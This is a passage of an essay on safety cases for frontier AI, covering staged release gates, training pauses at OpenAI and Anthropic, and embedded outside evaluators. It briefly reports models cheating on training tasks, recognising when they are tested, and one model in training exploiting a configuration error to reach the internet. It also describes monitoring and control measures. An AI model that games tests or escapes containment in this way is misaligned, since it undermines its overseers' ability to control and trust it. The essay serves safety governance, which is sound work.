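An inability argument is about a model, and most of the hazards in the firm's analysis involve more than that. Habli and colleagues, also mostly at York, propose a larger structure that they call the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It links four arguments, which for the example agent might cover the following:

- **Ethics:** whether the risks are fair to people who never agreed to them, such as patients in a hospital that licenses the agent.
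- **The system in its setting:** whether the barrier, the stop button and the customer's staff control the hazards together.
- **Models built for one purpose:** whether a small model that the firm trained to recognise bedside devices does so reliably.
- **The general-purpose model:** what the AI developer can show about dangerous abilities and obedience to hidden instructions.

The useful part of the argument is the links between known dangers and what the engineers did about them. Habli and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, so the engineers penalise the model in training for recommending it in that case. A reviewer should be able to trace the link from the danger to the training penalty and back.

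The BIG argument is a proposal illustrated with examples, so it doesn't show that companies using it have fewer accidents. But it does show how little the Goemans template covers. Even a perfect argument about what the model can't do would complete only part of the fourth item, and it wouldn't help decide whether a scan could crash a hospital's old machines.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes the broader complaint that AI developers start their safety cases too late. They finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing alarming. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds at it is only one of many checks. An AI developer following that practice would begin the safety case before training and record, for instance, why it left certain material about weapons out of the training data. It would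 keep the case up to date until it retired the model.

The same paper calls setting derived safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for advanced AI. In other fields, engineers derive requirements from the obligations in regulations and industry standards. A car maker can start from ISO 26262, which defines levels of safety integrity. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. The security firm can work back from its hazards to a rule about suppliers' systems, but it has no standard for judging whether 30,000 clean runs are enough. It has to defend that number from first principles in its safety case, and a different reviewer might want ten times as many.

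A safety case can't fully replace fixed requirements. Without them, the dispute moves from whether the agent meets the requirement to whether the argument is good enough, which is harder to settle. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* opposes turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the argument is meant to fit the system. That is a fair objection to prescribing the whole argument, but it is less convincing against fixing a few parts, such as the largest acceptable rate of serious acts, and leaving the developer to show how the agent stays below that rate.

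### When the developer argues its own side

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product, so it has a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when it finds some. The review that followed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan highlighted how safety cases can degenerate into paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

A tidy argument can also hide weak evidence. If a case depends on six independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. That leaves about a one-in-four chance that at least one claim is false, though a diagram showing six supported claims looks more reassuring than that.

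The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of making safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. This reply works if a team starts its safety case early, but Greenblatt's criticism seems right if the team assembles it the week before launch.

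Independent review is the usual remedy for bias. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case and somebody else reviews it before the decision-makers see it. The reviewer's most useful job is to look for defeaters. For the hospital version of the example agent, one defeater is that the hospital's inventory omits devices that staff plugged in last month. The firm could answer it by comparing the inventory with a week of network traffic. If a defeater has no answer, the reviewer should report it to the decision-makers, even if the rest of the case is sound.

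Some AI researchers would go further and have a second team write a "risk case", the best argument that the system is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that Britain's Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that risk cases and safety cases would work badly together. Since the developer is arguing for release, it seems sensible to pay someone to argue against it.

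Nobody has strong evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, and Buhl and colleagues note that most practitioners consider them effective. Serious accidents are so rare that a proper comparison of outcomes with and without safety cases would be very difficult.

### Learning the missing requirements in stages

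Before release, much of a safety case consists of predictions. In a staged release, the developer replaces some of them with observations by letting a few people use the system first. A gate separates each stage from the next. The developer decides in advance what it must show to pass the gate, what it will monitor afterwards, and which events will send the system back. The example agent might have four stages:

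| Stage | What the firm must show first | What it monitors | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test network | The network has no route to real systems | Every command and connection | Any attempt to leave the scope |
| Ten software companies | 30,000 clean runs by the agent, and 3,000 attempts stopped by the barrier | Blocked connections, slow machines, anything surprising | A blocked attempt that nobody can explain |
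| 1 per cent of all customers except hospitals | Fixes for every fault found at the ten companies | The same, plus customers' complaints | The same fault at two customers |
| Hospitals, one at a time | Tests on copies of bedside devices, and an inventory checked against network traffic | Response times of nearby devices | Any interruption to a device |

In the second stage, the firm might learn that three of the ten companies share accounts with suppliers and forgot to mention it. The firm would then require the customer's suppliers to confirm the list of shared accounts, a requirement it could not have known it needed before.

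Small stages reveal common faults much better than rare ones. At a million runs a year, 1 per cent of customers account for about 190 runs a week. A fault that occurs once in 100 runs has about an 85 per cent chance of appearing in the first week, but one that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 2 per cent chance. The firm would have to wait three years to see 30,000 runs at that pace. Early customers therefore can't replace the test network, and the firm should define a stage by the number of runs rather than by a length of time.

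### OpenAI's gates

AI developers have begun to set conditions that must be met before training as well as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on the model's tasks, which can include cheating. Requiring documentation during training partly answers the York complaint that safety cases come too late.

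OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines:

- Check the training tasks for ways to cheat, and penalise models that exploit them.
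- Track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels that block further progress.
- Attack the isolated test environments deliberately to find gaps.
- Store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them.
- Run live monitoring that can pause training automatically and call a member of staff.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, extends the approach to all three stages. During research, OpenAI emphasizes containment. For internal use, it adds close monitoring and tests of alignment, meaning how far a model acts as its developers intend. For release, it adds protection against misuse. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that OpenAI now has a safety-case process that calls for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training,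 and that the company accepts this will slow releases.

OpenAI has paused training under arrangements like these. During the August hold on its largest training run, it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and assessed paused workloads one by one before restarting them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The September stop lasted 11 days, IT Home reports, and followed an incident in which a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company has since built a "control room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, a requirement that an outsider could test by timing it.

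Evidence of alignment is much harder to specify. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. A release gate can therefore use such tests to check that a new model is better behaved than the last one, but a rule such as "no more than one violation in 10,000 runs" needs an absolute rate, which the tests can overestimate or underestimate.

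### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive described several delays in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The headline of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applies the six weeks to a model's release, but they concern the start of training. The essay describes three separate decisions:

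| Decision | Standard not yet met | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were too weak for more capable models | Anthropic |
| Limit employees' use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls | Anthropic |
| Move the start of the next model's pretraining from November to January | New, higher standards for security and alignment | Anthropic, which will decide in January whether to wait longer |

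CyberScoop quotes Amodei's explanation for the pause on general release, which was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports this pause. Amodei attributes the delay in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, to a higher standard and not to any incident.

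Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are substantial efforts, but none sets a standard that the model must meet. An outsider who knows that Anthropic fixed 18,000 issues can't tell how many remain, or how many it would tolerate in January.

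The delays are good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold itself back even when doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by his account, Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model for four months. The delays are weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, and only Anthropic can say what would satisfy it.

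### What stages can't protect against

A release gate can't prevent harm that happens before release, as in the Hugging Face incident. IT Home reports that OpenAI thinks risk rises again once employees use a model, because they can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Gates before training and internal use are therefore at least as important as the one before release.

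Staged release also works only if the firm can undo the harm from early mistakes. If the example agent slows down an office computer, the firm can apologise and add a speed limit. But if it interrupts a ventilator, the patient may die before the firm can correct the mistake. Safeguards against harms like this have to be in place before the first stage, so the firm still needs fixed requirements for them.

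A developer that sets its own gates can change them. Anthropic raised its standard for pretraining in November, and nothing in that arrangement would prevent it from lowering the standard next year. Amodei proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training or internal use, have government bodies or licensed testers check the models, and let regulators block training, internal use or release. Until such a law exists, developers can at least publish their gates in advance, as they could their capability thresholds.

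### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can also check a developer's case from inside the company. In his first essay on pacing AI, in September, Amodei admitted that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes this as a concession that a long report may be incomplete. Amodei's solution was embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has since brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

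ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the four organisations can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers. Apollo and Transluce will in effect be looking for defeaters, with far better access than readers of a published report have.

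METR used access to Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. If a safety case's expiry date allows for a year of expected improvement and progress doubles in speed, that allowance runs out in six months.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but observes that neither company has given full employee-like access, partly to protect its intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. The evaluators' job is reportedly to investigate and publish, and the developer still decides whether to proceed.

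At its last gate, the security firm could also let an outside tester and the hospital's engineers each veto the agent's first run there.
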